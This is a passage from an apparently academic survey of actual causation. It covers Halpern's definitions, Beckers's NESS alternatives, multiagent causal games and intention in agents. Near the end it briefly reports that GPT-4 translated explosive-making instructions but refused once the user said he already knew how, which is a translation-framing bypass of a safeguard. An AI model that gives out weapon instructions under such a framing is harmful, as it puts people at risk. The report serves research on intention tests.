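|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GS ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HS ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GS ← 0, HS ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the leader hadn't fired, the gunman wouldn't have either, and the enemy would have survived, so the leader's shot is a but-for cause. If only the gunman had held his fire, the leader would still have killed the enemy. Holding GS at its actual value of 1 doesn't make the gunman's shot a cause, because the leader's shot still kills the enemy. Changing both shots saves the enemy, but so does changing the leader's alone, so the pair fails the minimality clause AC3.

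Without the link HS = GS, this would be ordinary overdetermination, and the two shots would be a joint cause. With the link, the leader's shot passes the test by itself, so the gunman's shot is no longer part of a cause. Under the original and updated definitions, each shot is a cause, because we may suppose that the leader didn't fire. The modified definition doesn't allow such suppositions. This improved the verdicts on the loaded gun and the losing voters, but here it means that the gunman's shot doesn't count as a cause, even though he shot the victim.

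### Whom should a jury convict?

Rosenberg and Glymour ask what a court in The Hague should do with subordinates who were sure to obey orders. They call the verdict "morally intolerable" and would reject any theory that yields it, unless someone offers a plausible general principle that separates responsibility from causation.

Rosenberg and Glymour don't object to the same verdict on a machine. Suppose a component is stuck at 1 and forces a second component to 1, and either one is enough to produce the wrong output. An engineer who replaces only the second component will still have a broken machine, so fault-finders call the first the root cause. Rosenberg and Glymour report that Halpern, in personal communication, endorsed the verdict on these equations, but they don't report his reasons.

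Distinguishing a cause from a culprit doesn't resolve the problem, because the gunman can also score 0 on Halpern's separate measures of responsibility and blame. His degree of responsibility is 0 because his shot is not part of a cause, and his degree of blame is also 0 if he was certain that the leader would fire. In the earlier example of the ten marksmen, each man who unknowingly fired a blank had a degree of blame of 1/10, which is higher than that of the gunman, who knowingly fired a live bullet at his victim.

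A court could still convict him of conspiracy or attempted murder without finding that he caused the death. But it seems strange to call the shooting only an attempt when his bullet was lethal and hit its target.

Ranking situations by normality can't make the gunman's shot part of a cause. The situation in which nobody fires is the witness both for the two shots together and for the leader's shot alone. Any ranking that admits the pair therefore also admits the leader's shot, and AC3 again excludes the pair.

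### A gunman who usually obeys

Rosenberg and Glymour show that the trouble remains when obedience is only probable, as it is with real subordinates, who sometimes refuse. Halpern deals with chance by dividing a probabilistic story into deterministic ones and adding up the probabilities of those in which the event is a cause.

Suppose the gunman fires with probability p if the leader does, and never fires otherwise. When he obeys, the equations are the ones above, and his shot is not a cause of the death. In the other cases he doesn't fire, and his not firing isn't a cause either. So the probability that what he did was a cause is 0 for every value of p.

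This argument depends on his never firing without the leader. Suppose he would fire 90% of the time if the leader did and 10% of the time if the leader didn't. If he is never contrary, meaning that he never fires only because the leader didn't, his dispositions divide as follows:

| The gunman's disposition | Probability | His shot, if both men fire |
|---|---|---|
| Fires whatever the leader does | 10% | part of a joint cause |
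| Fires only if the leader does | 80% | not part of a cause |
| Never fires | 10% | he doesn't fire |

Given that both men fired, the probability that the gunman's shot was part of a cause is 10/90, or 1/9. This probability would be higher if he were more willing to kill on his own initiative and lowest if he were perfectly obedient, so under this definition he could defend himself by saying that he was only following orders.

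### Separating the order from the shot

The model uses one variable for both the leader's order and his shot. We can add a variable, OR, for the order and let both men act on it, so that GS = OR, HS = OR and ED = max(GS, HS).

| | OR (order) | GS (leader) | HS (gunman) | ED (death) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GS ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
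| HS ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GS ← 0, HS ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order is a but-for cause. Neither shot is a cause by itself, but the enemy would have survived if neither had been fired, so the two shots are a joint cause. The order's degree of responsibility is 1, and each shot's is 1/2. If the leader would have fired even without giving the order, the order is no longer a but-for cause, but the two shots are still a joint cause.

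This model also fits the story better. The men fire at the same moment, so the gunman can't be reacting to the leader's shot. If the leader's gun had jammed after he gave the order, the gunman would presumably have fired anyway, whereas HS = GS implies that he wouldn't.

But a change to the story can make the first model right. Suppose the leader gives no order, and the gunman watches him and fires as soon as he does. The enemy dies an hour later from two wounds, either of which would have killed him. In this version the gunman does react to the leader's shot, and he is again not part of a cause.

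Adding a different variable makes the gunman's shot part of a cause here. Let LH stand for the leader's bullet hitting the enemy, with LH = GS and ED = max(LH, HS). If something had stopped the leader's bullet in flight, the gunman would still have fired, because he had seen the leader shoot. The enemy would have survived only if both the bullet and the gunman had been stopped, so the gunman's shot and the leader's hit are a joint cause. Most killings involve an intermediate step like this that a model can include.

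These replies make the gunman part of a cause, which is probably enough for a jury, but they don't fully answer the objection to the definition. The smaller model of the second story implies nothing false about who would have lived or died, yet the gunman isn't part of a cause in it. LH only adds a step to an existing path, and Halpern and Hitchcock advised that such steps shouldn't matter. The verdict on the gunman therefore depends on whether the model includes LH, so a prosecutor would include it and a defence lawyer would leave it out. The definition's three clauses don't settle which variables to include.

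### Two officers shout "Charge!"

The earlier example of the major and the sergeant is a useful contrast. Both shout "Charge!" at a corporal, who charges. The corporal obeys the sergeant only if the major is silent, and he would have stayed where he was if the major had shouted "Halt!" The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer introduced the example in 2000 and credited it to Bas van Fraassen.

Let M and S stand for the two officers' orders, where 1 means "Charge!", 0 means "Halt!" and −1 means silence. C is 1 if the corporal charges. The equation is C = M if M is not −1, and C = S otherwise.

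| | M (major) | S (sergeant) | C (corporal charges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M ← −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| S ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M ← −1, S ← 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation is the same as for the gang, and AC3 again excludes the pair, but this time most people agree with the result. The older definitions count the sergeant as a cause, because under them we may suppose that the major was silent. Halpern and Pearl didn't think this was a problem, though they showed how adding variables could change it.

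The two subordinates differ in what they contributed. The gunman's bullet would have killed the enemy whatever the leader did. The sergeant's order would have achieved nothing if the major had shouted "Halt!", and it had no effect on a corporal who was listening to someone else. The modified definition doesn't capture this difference, because in both cases it depends only on whether the outcome would disappear.

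The difference between the two cases shows up when we add detail. Adding a variable for the leader's bullet hitting made the gunman part of a cause. Adding the same kind of variable for the major, recording what the corporal heard him shout, doesn't do the same for the sergeant. Changing what the corporal heard from "Charge!" to "Halt!" is enough by itself to stop the charge, so AC3 still excludes any group that includes the sergeant's order.

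### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Beckers traces the trouble to what the modified definition means by "enough". The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in the 1980s that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). On this view, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had formulated a similar idea in 1965. Beckers (2020) notes in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* that both men drew on the work of the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

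Wright's test correctly counts the gunman's shot as a cause of the death. The shot was sufficient by itself, and removing it leaves an empty set of conditions, which is not sufficient. The leader's shot was also sufficient, but that doesn't change the result.

Pearl appealed to this idea when he first defined actual causation, but Beckers complains that he soon left it for more complicated notions, and that later authors mostly adjusted definitions to fit examples. Beckers goes back to it and distinguishes three strengths of sufficiency. A set of events is:

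- *weakly sufficient* if the outcome occurs when we set those events and leave every other variable to its equation;
- *directly sufficient* if the outcome occurs when we set those events and give all the other variables any values we like;
- *strongly sufficient* if it directly guarantees some collection of events that includes the outcome, so that the guarantee can run through intermediate steps.

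The gunman's shot is weakly, directly and strongly sufficient for the death. Holding his fire is also weakly sufficient, because the leader would then fire and the enemy would still die. It is not directly or strongly sufficient, because the enemy would live if we also stopped the leader from firing.

### The modified definition as a weak NESS test

Beckers proves that the modified definition, for outcomes of the form Y = y, is equivalent to a NESS test that uses weak sufficiency in the actual context. The proof is short. Write w\* for the actual values of the variables in W. The test has two requirements:

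1. The actual events X = x and W = w\* are weakly sufficient for Y = y. This always holds when both occurred, which is why the modified definition needs no sufficiency clause.
2. For some alternative x′, the events X = x′ and W = w\* are not weakly sufficient for Y = y. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*] Y ≠ y, which is AC2.

The theorem justifies the modified definition without relying on how well it handles examples. Beckers finds no such reading of the 2001 and 2005 versions, whose sufficient sets may include events that never happened. The theorem also shows that any collection of actual events meets the first requirement, because it is weakly sufficient for any actual outcome, even an unrelated one. Only the second requirement can therefore rule out actual events as causes, and the gunman fails it because the leader is still there.

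### A definition that counts the gunman

The three strengths of sufficiency can apply in the actual context or in every context. "Necessary" can also mean two things: either some alternative to the cause would spoil the sufficiency, or leaving the cause out of the set would. The combinations yield twelve definitions. One is impossible to satisfy and several turn out to be equivalent, which leaves the modified definition and five others. Beckers rejects four of the five:

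| Sufficiency | What spoils it | Why Beckers rejects the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | an alternative to the cause | Only a variable that appears in the outcome's own equation can be a cause |
| Weak, in every context | an alternative to the cause | Billy's throw causes the bottle to shatter |
| Weak, in every context | leaving the cause out | Some but-for causes are not causes |
| Strong | leaving the cause out | Flipping the railway switch causes the train to arrive |

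The survivor, which Beckers applied to the ranch vote, combines strong sufficiency with an alternative to the cause. X = x is a cause of Y = y if AC1 holds and there are a set of variables W, a set N that includes Y, and an alternative x′ such that:

- *Sufficiency.* (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w\*, C ← c] N = n\*, for every setting c of the variables C outside X, W and N.
- *Necessity.* For every subset S of N that includes Y, and every setting s of S in which Y = y, some setting t of the variables T outside X, W and S gives (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*, T ← t] S ≠ s.

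As in AC3, no smaller group of events may meet these conditions. The variables in N are the steps between the cause and the outcome, plus the outcome itself, and n\* lists their actual values. The conditions require the cause to belong to a set of actual events that guarantees the outcome through those steps, whatever happens elsewhere. If the alternative replaces the cause, the set must no longer guarantee the outcome through those steps or any subset of them.

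To test whether the gunman's shot is a cause, we leave W empty and let N contain only ED. If HS is 1, the enemy dies whether GS is 0 or 1, so the first condition holds. If HS is 0, setting GS to 0 saves the enemy, so the second condition holds. The gunman's shot is therefore a cause by itself, and so is the leader's.

The sergeant's order still isn't a cause. It doesn't guarantee a charge, since the major might shout "Halt!". Adding the major's actual order to the set does guarantee a charge, but the major's order is enough alone, and the charge is still guaranteed if the sergeant says something else. In the five-variable model, Suzy's throw is also still a cause of the shattering, and Billy's is not.

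### Six ways to load a gun

Beckers also argues that the modified definition is inconsistent across small changes to a story. He returns to the prisoner who dies if D fires a gun that somebody else has loaded, or if A fires his own. X is 1 if the other person loads D's gun, and Y is 1 if the prisoner dies, so Y = (X and D) or A. In every version, D's gun is loaded and A shoots. The versions differ in whether D shoots and in how D's and A's decisions are linked.

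The table shows whether loading the gun is a cause of the death, counting parts of causes as causes.

| How D and A are linked | D shoots | Updated definition | Modified definition | Beckers's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| D shoots because A does (D = A) | yes | no | no | yes |
| A shoots because D does (A = D) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No link | no | no | no | no |
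| D holds back because A shoots (D = 1 − A) | no | yes | no | no |
| A shoots because D holds back (A = 1 − D) | no | yes | yes | no |

Under Beckers's definition, loading the gun is a cause if and only if D fires it. The original definition is also consistent, but only because loading the gun is a cause under it in every case.

The second row describes the gang again, with A as the leader and D as the obedient gunman. Neither the gunman's shot nor the loading of his gun is part of a cause. In the third row the roles are reversed, and loading the leader's gun is part of a cause. The prisoner would have survived if that gun had been empty and the follower hadn't fired, but neither change alone would have saved him. The follower's shot is therefore part of a cause as well, but only because the modeller included a variable for loading the leader's gun.

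In the last row, D's not firing and the loading of his gun are a joint cause of the prisoner's death under the modified definition, though it is hard to see what the loading contributed. If D had pulled the trigger and the gun had been empty, nobody would have killed the prisoner, because A shoots only if D doesn't pull the trigger.

Beckers concedes that somebody might find a consistent rationale for these answers. A defender of the modified definition could instead treat the variations as evidence that the model is missing variables. Halpern and Pearl distinguished Suzy from Billy by recording whose rock hit the bottle, and we can likewise record whose bullet hit the prisoner. Let DH = min(X, D) represent whether D's bullet hits, let AH = A represent whether A's bullet hits, and let Y = max(DH, AH).

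With these two variables, the modified definition agrees with Beckers's in all six rows. In the second row, emptying D's gun and stopping A's bullet would together save the prisoner, but neither would alone, so loading the gun is now part of a cause. In the last row, we can hold fixed that D's bullet didn't hit. If D then pulls the trigger, A doesn't shoot and the prisoner lives. Not pulling the trigger is therefore a cause by itself, and loading the gun is no longer part of one.

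So the modified definition can give the answers that Beckers wants if the modeller records which bullets hit. That is reasonable evidence to ask for at a murder trial. Beckers's definition gives the same answers without that evidence, which is an advantage when nobody has asked which bullets hit.

### What the stronger test lets in

The stronger test also gives bad results, some for the same reason that it counts the gunman's shot as a cause. The shot counts because it guarantees the death whatever the leader does. The bodyguard's needless antidote likewise guarantees the victim's survival whatever the assassin does, so in the three-variable model the test counts it as a full cause of the survival, rather than only part of one as under the modified definition.

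The railway switch is also a problem for Beckers's definition. In the model with variables for blocked tracks, the engineer's flip and the clear right-hand track together guarantee that the train arrives. Without the flip, the clear right-hand track doesn't guarantee arrival, because the left-hand track might be blocked. The definition therefore counts the flip by itself as a cause, even though both tracks were clear. In the ranch vote, it also counts the three opponents of the round-up as causes of the round-up.

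Beckers gives a more abstract example in which an event qualifies as a cause under his definition even though no intervention makes the outcome depend on it. We can retell it as another railway story. A train is running, and the engineer sends it down the main line. Otherwise it would have gone down one of two side tracks, depending on how a second switch was set. All three tracks lead to the station, and a single variable records which track the train takes or that it has stopped.

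Choosing the main line guarantees that the running train takes a particular track and arrives. Not choosing it leaves the track to the second switch, so it does not guarantee the arrival by way of any particular track. The engineer's choice is therefore a cause of the arrival. If there were only one side track, the choice would not be a cause. It is hard to see why a second side track should make this difference, though Beckers finds both answers plausible in his abstract example.

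### Causes that work along different paths

Beckers had earlier proposed another definition, which stays closer to Wright's test and is in some ways simpler. It has three steps:

1. An event is a direct NESS cause if it and some other actual events are directly sufficient for the outcome, and those other events are not sufficient without it.
2. An event is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from it to the outcome.
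3. A NESS cause counts as a cause only if some alternative to it would not have produced the same outcome along the same path, or along a path made up of some of the same variables.

The third step is needed because Wright's test alone counts too many things as causes. If Suzy hadn't thrown, her rock wouldn't have hit the bottle, so Billy's rock would have hit it. The second step would then count her not throwing as a cause of the bottle shattering. The third step rules this out because her throwing would have shattered the bottle along part of the same path, through the variable for her rock's hit.

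Under an earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens, an action did not count as a cause if the alternative would also have caused the outcome, by any path. This ruled out the shot fired by the trainee assassin whose supervisor was ready to shoot, because the trainee's failure to shoot would have caused the death through the supervisor. A definition that distinguishes between paths counts the trainee's shot as a cause, because it kills the victim directly.

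The gunman is also a cause on this definition, because his shot is sufficient for the death and his holding fire wouldn't have contributed to it along any path. In the model with blocked tracks, the engineer's flip is not a cause of the train's arrival, because sending the train left would have made it arrive just as directly. But in Hall's model, which has separate variables for "went left" and "went right", the two routes are different paths and the flip is a cause. Beckers's two definitions give opposite answers about the blocked tracks, and both depend on the choice of variables, much as the modified definition does.

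### No agreed replacement

Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2023) also criticise the modified definition, arguing in *Dynamic Causality* that it gives counterintuitive results for some simple causal models. Two of them, Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan, had earlier worked with Halpern, using his definition to study responsibility in teams. The 2023 paper changes how one evaluates statements in a causal model, which leads to a different definition of a cause. The new definition makes causes easier to compute and gives results the group considers intuitive for the models it criticises. It gives the same results as the modified definition on the widely discussed examples, so those examples can't be used to choose between the two.

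Many other definitions have been proposed. Hitchcock (2021) lists fifteen works that try to refine Pearl's definition within the same framework, and calls the list incomplete. Andreas and Günther observe in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* that accounts more elaborate than the but-for test save the counterfactual approach only by giving up the idea that causation is just dependence between actual events.

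They have proposed a difference-making definition, which Beckers calls "damaged beyond repair" in *What Does It Take To Make A Difference?*. According to Beckers, the definition can count one event as a cause of another even when no chain of equations leads from the first to the second. He attributes this to their non-standard definition of a causal model. This objection is more serious than the one based on the gang case, because neither side would accept such a cause, whereas Halpern accepted the verdict on the gunman.

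Halpern and Beckers also disagree about how to choose a definition. Halpern ended his 2015 paper by urging researchers to keep exploring examples and how causation interacts with normality, responsibility and blame. Beckers concluded that studying examples can't produce agreement, because there are too many of them and even more intuitions about them.

In his most recent proposal, *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers derives a definition from what he thinks actual causation is for, which is helping people communicate and learn causal models. He does not rely on intuitions about examples. His definition covers both deterministic models and models in which the same causes can have different effects. By contrast, Halpern and Pass's general definition still does not count the gunman as a cause in the three-variable model if it holds only actual values fixed.

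## Several agents acting over many steps

A distracted driver is heading for an obstacle in a car that can brake by itself. A detection system signals to a driving assistant, the assistant brakes, and there is no collision. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, treat the driver, the detection system and the assistant as three agents and ask which of them prevented the collision.

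In their model, O is 1 if there is an obstacle and ATT is 1 if the driver is paying attention. HD is 1 if the human driver keeps driving and 0 if he brakes, and DA is the same for the driving assistant. ODS is 1 if the obstacle detection system sends a signal, and COL is 1 if there is a collision. The context sets O and ATT. The other equations are:

- HD = 1 − min(O, ATT)
- ODS = O
- DA = min(HD, 1 − ODS)
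- COL = min(DA, HD, O)

| | O | HD | ODS | DA | COL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ODS ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DA ← 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HD ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| O ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The signal and the assistant's braking are each but-for causes of there being no collision. The driver's carrying on is not part of any cause, because the car can't crash if he brakes. The obstacle isn't part of a cause either. It caused the signal that prevented the collision, but without the obstacle there would have been nothing to hit. The boulder that made the hiker duck wasn't part of a cause for the same reason.

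If the driver had been paying attention, he and the assistant would both have braked. The car would then have crashed only if neither had braked, so their braking would have been a joint cause of its not crashing. The assistant does the same thing in both cases, but its braking is a cause by itself when the driver isn't paying attention and only part of a cause when he is.

These equations never produce a crash, because the detection system never misses an obstacle. An accident investigator would have to add a possible fault, such as a broken sensor. If the sensor failed while the driver was distracted, each of these would be a but-for cause of the crash: the obstacle, the driver's inattention, his carrying on, the missing signal and the assistant's carrying on.

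### Turning the model into a game

Kerkhove and colleagues turn a causal model like this one into a concurrent game structure, a map of the states that agents can reach through their moves. They do it in four steps:

1. Separate the variables that agents control (HD, ODS and DA) from those that belong to the environment (O, ATT and COL).
2. Put the agents in order. The driver and the detection system move first, at the same time. The assistant moves second, because its equation depends on what they do.
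3. Give every combination of moves its own state. The car game has one starting state, four states after the first round and eight after the second.
4. Treat each move as an intervention, and let the environment's variables follow their equations.

In the game, agents can depart from their equations, as when the assistant drives on despite the signal. If every agent follows its equation, the game ends with what actually happened. If some agents depart from their equations and the rest follow theirs, it ends with the result of intervening on the departing agents' variables.

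Kerkhove and colleagues use this to connect causes with strategies. If a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome, the group could have prevented it by moving differently while everyone else followed the equations. For causes that need a witness, one can hold the witness's variables fixed before building the game. If agents control all those variables, those agents can instead join the group and repeat their actual moves.

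These results are stated as equivalences, but the direction from strategies to causes needs two repairs. The first is to check AC3, the minimality clause, which the proofs omit. The detection system and the assistant could have produced a crash together, but they are not a joint cause of the car avoiding a collision, because each is a cause alone. The second repair is to require agents who join as part of the witness to repeat their actual moves. An attentive driver and the assistant could crash the car by both driving on, but that doesn't make the driver's braking a cause by itself, because if we hold the assistant's braking fixed, the car is safe whatever the driver does.

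Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge that the game is also little help in finding causes other than but-for causes, because one has to know the witness already. Each game covers only one context.

The car game also assumes that the driver keeps to his rule when we change another agent's move. A driver who knew that somebody had switched off the detection system would probably watch the road. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) therefore represents agents' decision rules as variables too, so that a change to the game can change the rules that agents choose. Each agent's best rule may depend on the others', and several combinations of rules may be stable. If several are, we have to ask what an intervention would do in each one. We can't apply Halpern's definition directly to that question, because it requires a model with no feedback and exactly one solution.

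### Policies as equations

In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic kept the rules fixed but studied longer sequences of actions. The models in the title describe a team whose members each see only part of the situation. At every step, each agent makes an observation and updates its information state, which contains everything it uses to choose an action. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each information state. The agents' actions and chance then determine the next state of the world.

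Probabilities alone don't tell us what would have happened if an agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. The three researchers therefore rewrite the model as equations, each with its own function f and its own exogenous noise U:

- State of the world: Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, U)
- Observations: Oₜ = f(Sₜ, U)
- Information state of agent i: Iᵢ,ₜ = f(Iᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Oᵢ,ₜ, U)
- Action of agent i: Aᵢ,ₜ = f(Iᵢ,ₜ, U)

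The context fixes all the noise and therefore the whole history. To change an early action, we replace its equation and run the history again with the same noise. The world then develops differently, so the agents observe different things and may act differently later, although nobody's policy has changed.

Different equations can fit the same probabilities. Suppose an agent calls red or blue and wins half the time with either call. In one model, the noise determines whether the agent wins, whatever it calls. In another, the noise determines the winning colour, and the agent wins if it called that colour. After a win, changing the call makes no difference in the first model but turns the win into a loss in the second, so the call is a cause of the win only in the second. We could not determine which model is right from any record of wins and losses.

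Triantafyllou and colleagues choose models in which a different action can lead to a different next state only if it makes that state more likely relative to the one that actually followed. This favours the first model of the coloured calls. The convention is reasonable, but some conclusions about causes will depend on it.

### An assassin with two chances

An assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water before dinner. His policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first opportunity, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

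P1 and P2 stand for poisoning at the first and second opportunities, and D stands for the death. The assassin poisons the victim at the second opportunity exactly when he did not at the first, so P2 = 1 − P1. Either poisoning is fatal, so D = max(P1, P2). Under the modified definition, the first poisoning is a cause of the death, because we can hold fixed that he did nothing at the second opportunity, and the victim would then have survived without the first poisoning.

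If we could not hold anything fixed, we would have to intervene on both actions to save the victim, and the poisoning and the later restraint would be a joint cause of death. Triantafyllou and colleagues find it odd to call the restraint part of a cause, because the assassin held back only because he had already poisoned the water. Otherwise, he would have faced a different decision. They propose a property called *counterfactual eligibility*, which allows an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information state in the witness situation as it actually had.

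The modified definition gives the right answer here but doesn't always satisfy this property. It also does badly by their standards in a second story. A bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or his wine, and the assassin watches and puts poison in the other drink. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison.

| | Antidote | Poison | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
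| What actually happened | water | wine | dies |
| Bodyguard chooses wine | wine | water | dies |
| Bodyguard chooses wine, poison held fixed | wine | wine | lives |
| Assassin chooses water | water | water | lives |

The assassin's choice is a but-for cause of the death. The bodyguard's choice is also a cause under the modified definition, because we can hold fixed the fact that the poison is in the wine. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, since the assassin would have avoided the antidote wherever it was.

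Their second property, *actual cause-witness minimality*, rules out the bodyguard's choice as a cause. It extends AC3 to the facts held fixed by requiring that no smaller selection from the candidate cause and those facts combined can supply a cause. In the third row, we hold fixed the assassin's choice, which is a cause by itself, so the bodyguard's choice fails this requirement.

The story has the same structure as the earlier one about two people and one light, in which the second person always matched the first. Ranking situations by normality doesn't resolve the case. An assassin who puts poison in the same drink as the antidote behaves abnormally, so if we accept only witnesses at least as normal as what happened, neither man caused the death.

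### A definition based on what agents knew

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition with both properties. The actions X = x are a cause, given other actions W set to w′, if:

- Setting X to x′ and W to w′ removes the outcome, and no smaller group of these actions could remove it with any settings.
- Each agent with an action in X would have had the same information state when taking it.
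- Each agent with an action in W would have had a different information state.

In the first story, the first poisoning is then the cause of death, and the second opportunity is only a circumstance. In the second story, the assassin's choice is the cause and the bodyguard's isn't.

The new definition doesn't fix the example that introduced the problem, in which the bodyguard's antidote provokes the poisoning. The witness is still coffee with poison and no antidote. The bodyguard would have acted on the same information, while the assassin would have seen that there was no antidote, so the antidote is again a cause of survival. The equations for the assassin with two chances match those for the earlier assassin with a backup and for the bodyguard. Information states can't distinguish these stories either, because in each the second action responds to the first, so distinguishing them would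 still require a ranking by normality.

The bottle example is also a problem. We may change or hold fixed only actions, so we can no longer hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. If the children throw without seeing each other, their throws are a joint cause and Billy's counts as much as Suzy's. If Billy sees Suzy throw before he throws, his throw becomes a circumstance and hers is the only cause. The answer therefore depends on whether Billy was watching, even though that has nothing to do with whose rock broke the bottle.

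The values in w′ also need not be the actual ones, so the definition drops the restriction that Halpern introduced in 2015. It still doesn't count the obedient gunman as part of a cause, because stopping the gang leader would have been enough.

### Why a team failed to win at cards

To see how often the older definitions violate the two properties, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a card game called Goofspiel. Their version has two teams of two, and each player holds cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, a prize card is turned up, all four players play a card at the same time, and the team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize card's value. The team with more points after N rounds wins.

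Two artificial players followed fixed rules. One matched the prize card whenever it could, and the other played its highest card for valuable prizes and its lowest for the rest. Their opponents chose partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the two players had lost or drawn, and searched exhaustively for causes of their failure to win that involved at most four actions, including those in the witness.

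In the games with six cards, the two players took twelve actions between them. In at least half of these games, causes under the modified definition included two or more actions that counterfactual eligibility would exclude. The but-for test included three or more such actions. Most games had at least 13 causes under the modified definition, and in most of them four or more of these causes failed the minimality property.

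In the most affected games, correcting the violations changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. With Chockler and Halpern's measure, correcting for minimality changed the result in only one of the 250 games.

Even a simple history can have many causes. In one game, the prizes came up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, all four players matched every prize, and the game ended 0–0. Under the new definition, this game had 19 combinations of a cause and a witness. For instance, the first player could have won the game for its team by playing a 1 or a 2 in the first round instead of a 5.

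The experiment shows that the disagreement also arises outside invented stories about assassins. It can't show which definition is right, because the new one satisfies both properties by design. It also assumed that investigators knew every policy and all the noise, which they rarely would after a real failure. Not all later work on groups of agents has followed the 2022 proposal. Kerkhove and colleagues in 2025 and the AUDITA auditing system in 2026 both used the modified definition.

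### Causing something on purpose

Information states describe what an agent knew but leave out what it wanted. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) connects actual causation with intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the outcome too.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to him and the fire costs him 1, so he gains 9 by starting it and nothing otherwise. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone, gaining 10 instead of 9, so he intended to get the payout. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still do better to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

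The formal definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂. It requires a set of outcomes Y, which includes the intended one, and for each outcome a set of contexts in which we guarantee it. The condition is

E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π̂, with the outcomes in Y guaranteed],

where E is the average over contexts. No smaller set of outcomes or contexts may satisfy the condition. This excludes lucky successes. A program that recommends videos to increase viewing time doesn't intend the extra time it gets when a user falls asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition, by contrast, an agent could intend an outcome that it had no power to influence.

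Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The argument follows the three clauses:

1. The decision and the outcome both occurred, so AC1 holds.
2. Suppose the agent had followed π̂ in this context, with any other guaranteed outcomes held at their actual values. If the intended outcome had still occurred, guaranteeing it in this context would have been unnecessary, and a smaller set of contexts would have satisfied the condition. So the outcome would not have occurred, and AC2 holds.
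3. The cause is a single decision, so AC3 holds.

Their own version of the second step holds nothing fixed, which would make every such decision a but-for cause. That works if the agent acts for the sake of one outcome, but not always if it wants two. Suppose Suzy will win a bet if the bottle shatters and Billy's rock doesn't hit it. If she doesn't throw, Billy's rock hits and she loses. She would still lose if only one of the two outcomes were guaranteed, because either Billy's rock would hit the bottle or nothing would shatter it. She could win without throwing only if both were guaranteed, so she intends both.

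Yet Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause of the shattering. The theorem is therefore true with Halpern's definition but would be false with the but-for test. Her case also contradicts Ward and colleagues' corollary that an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under all its policies.

The converse of the theorem is false. Bob's fire was a but-for cause of the damage to Alice's car, and Bob knew it would be, but he didn't intend the damage.

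The words "in the agent's own model" also matter. Ward and colleagues retell a story from philosophy about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His driving caused his uncle's death, but in his own model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he didn't cause it intentionally. An agent's model can also contain causes that don't exist. The marksman who was wrongly certain he had the live bullet was a cause of the prisoner's death only in his own model.

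Since we usually can't inspect an agent's model, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test: guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to a program trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it still went to the end, so collecting the coin was not its reason for going there. A program trained with coins in varied places did change course.

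The test is less reliable with language models, because a guarantee has to be stated in words. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More plausibly, naming the explosive made the model recognise what the text was about or give more weight to the danger.

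### Causes in a history of actions

Some researchers define causes using the situation calculus instead of structural equations. In this logical language, a situation is a history of actions, and rules specify when each action is possible and what it changes. Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance, building on work by Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski, define the *primary cause* of an effect as the action that made the effect true, provided the effect then stayed true. Earlier actions that made the primary cause possible, or enabled it to have its effect, are indirect causes.

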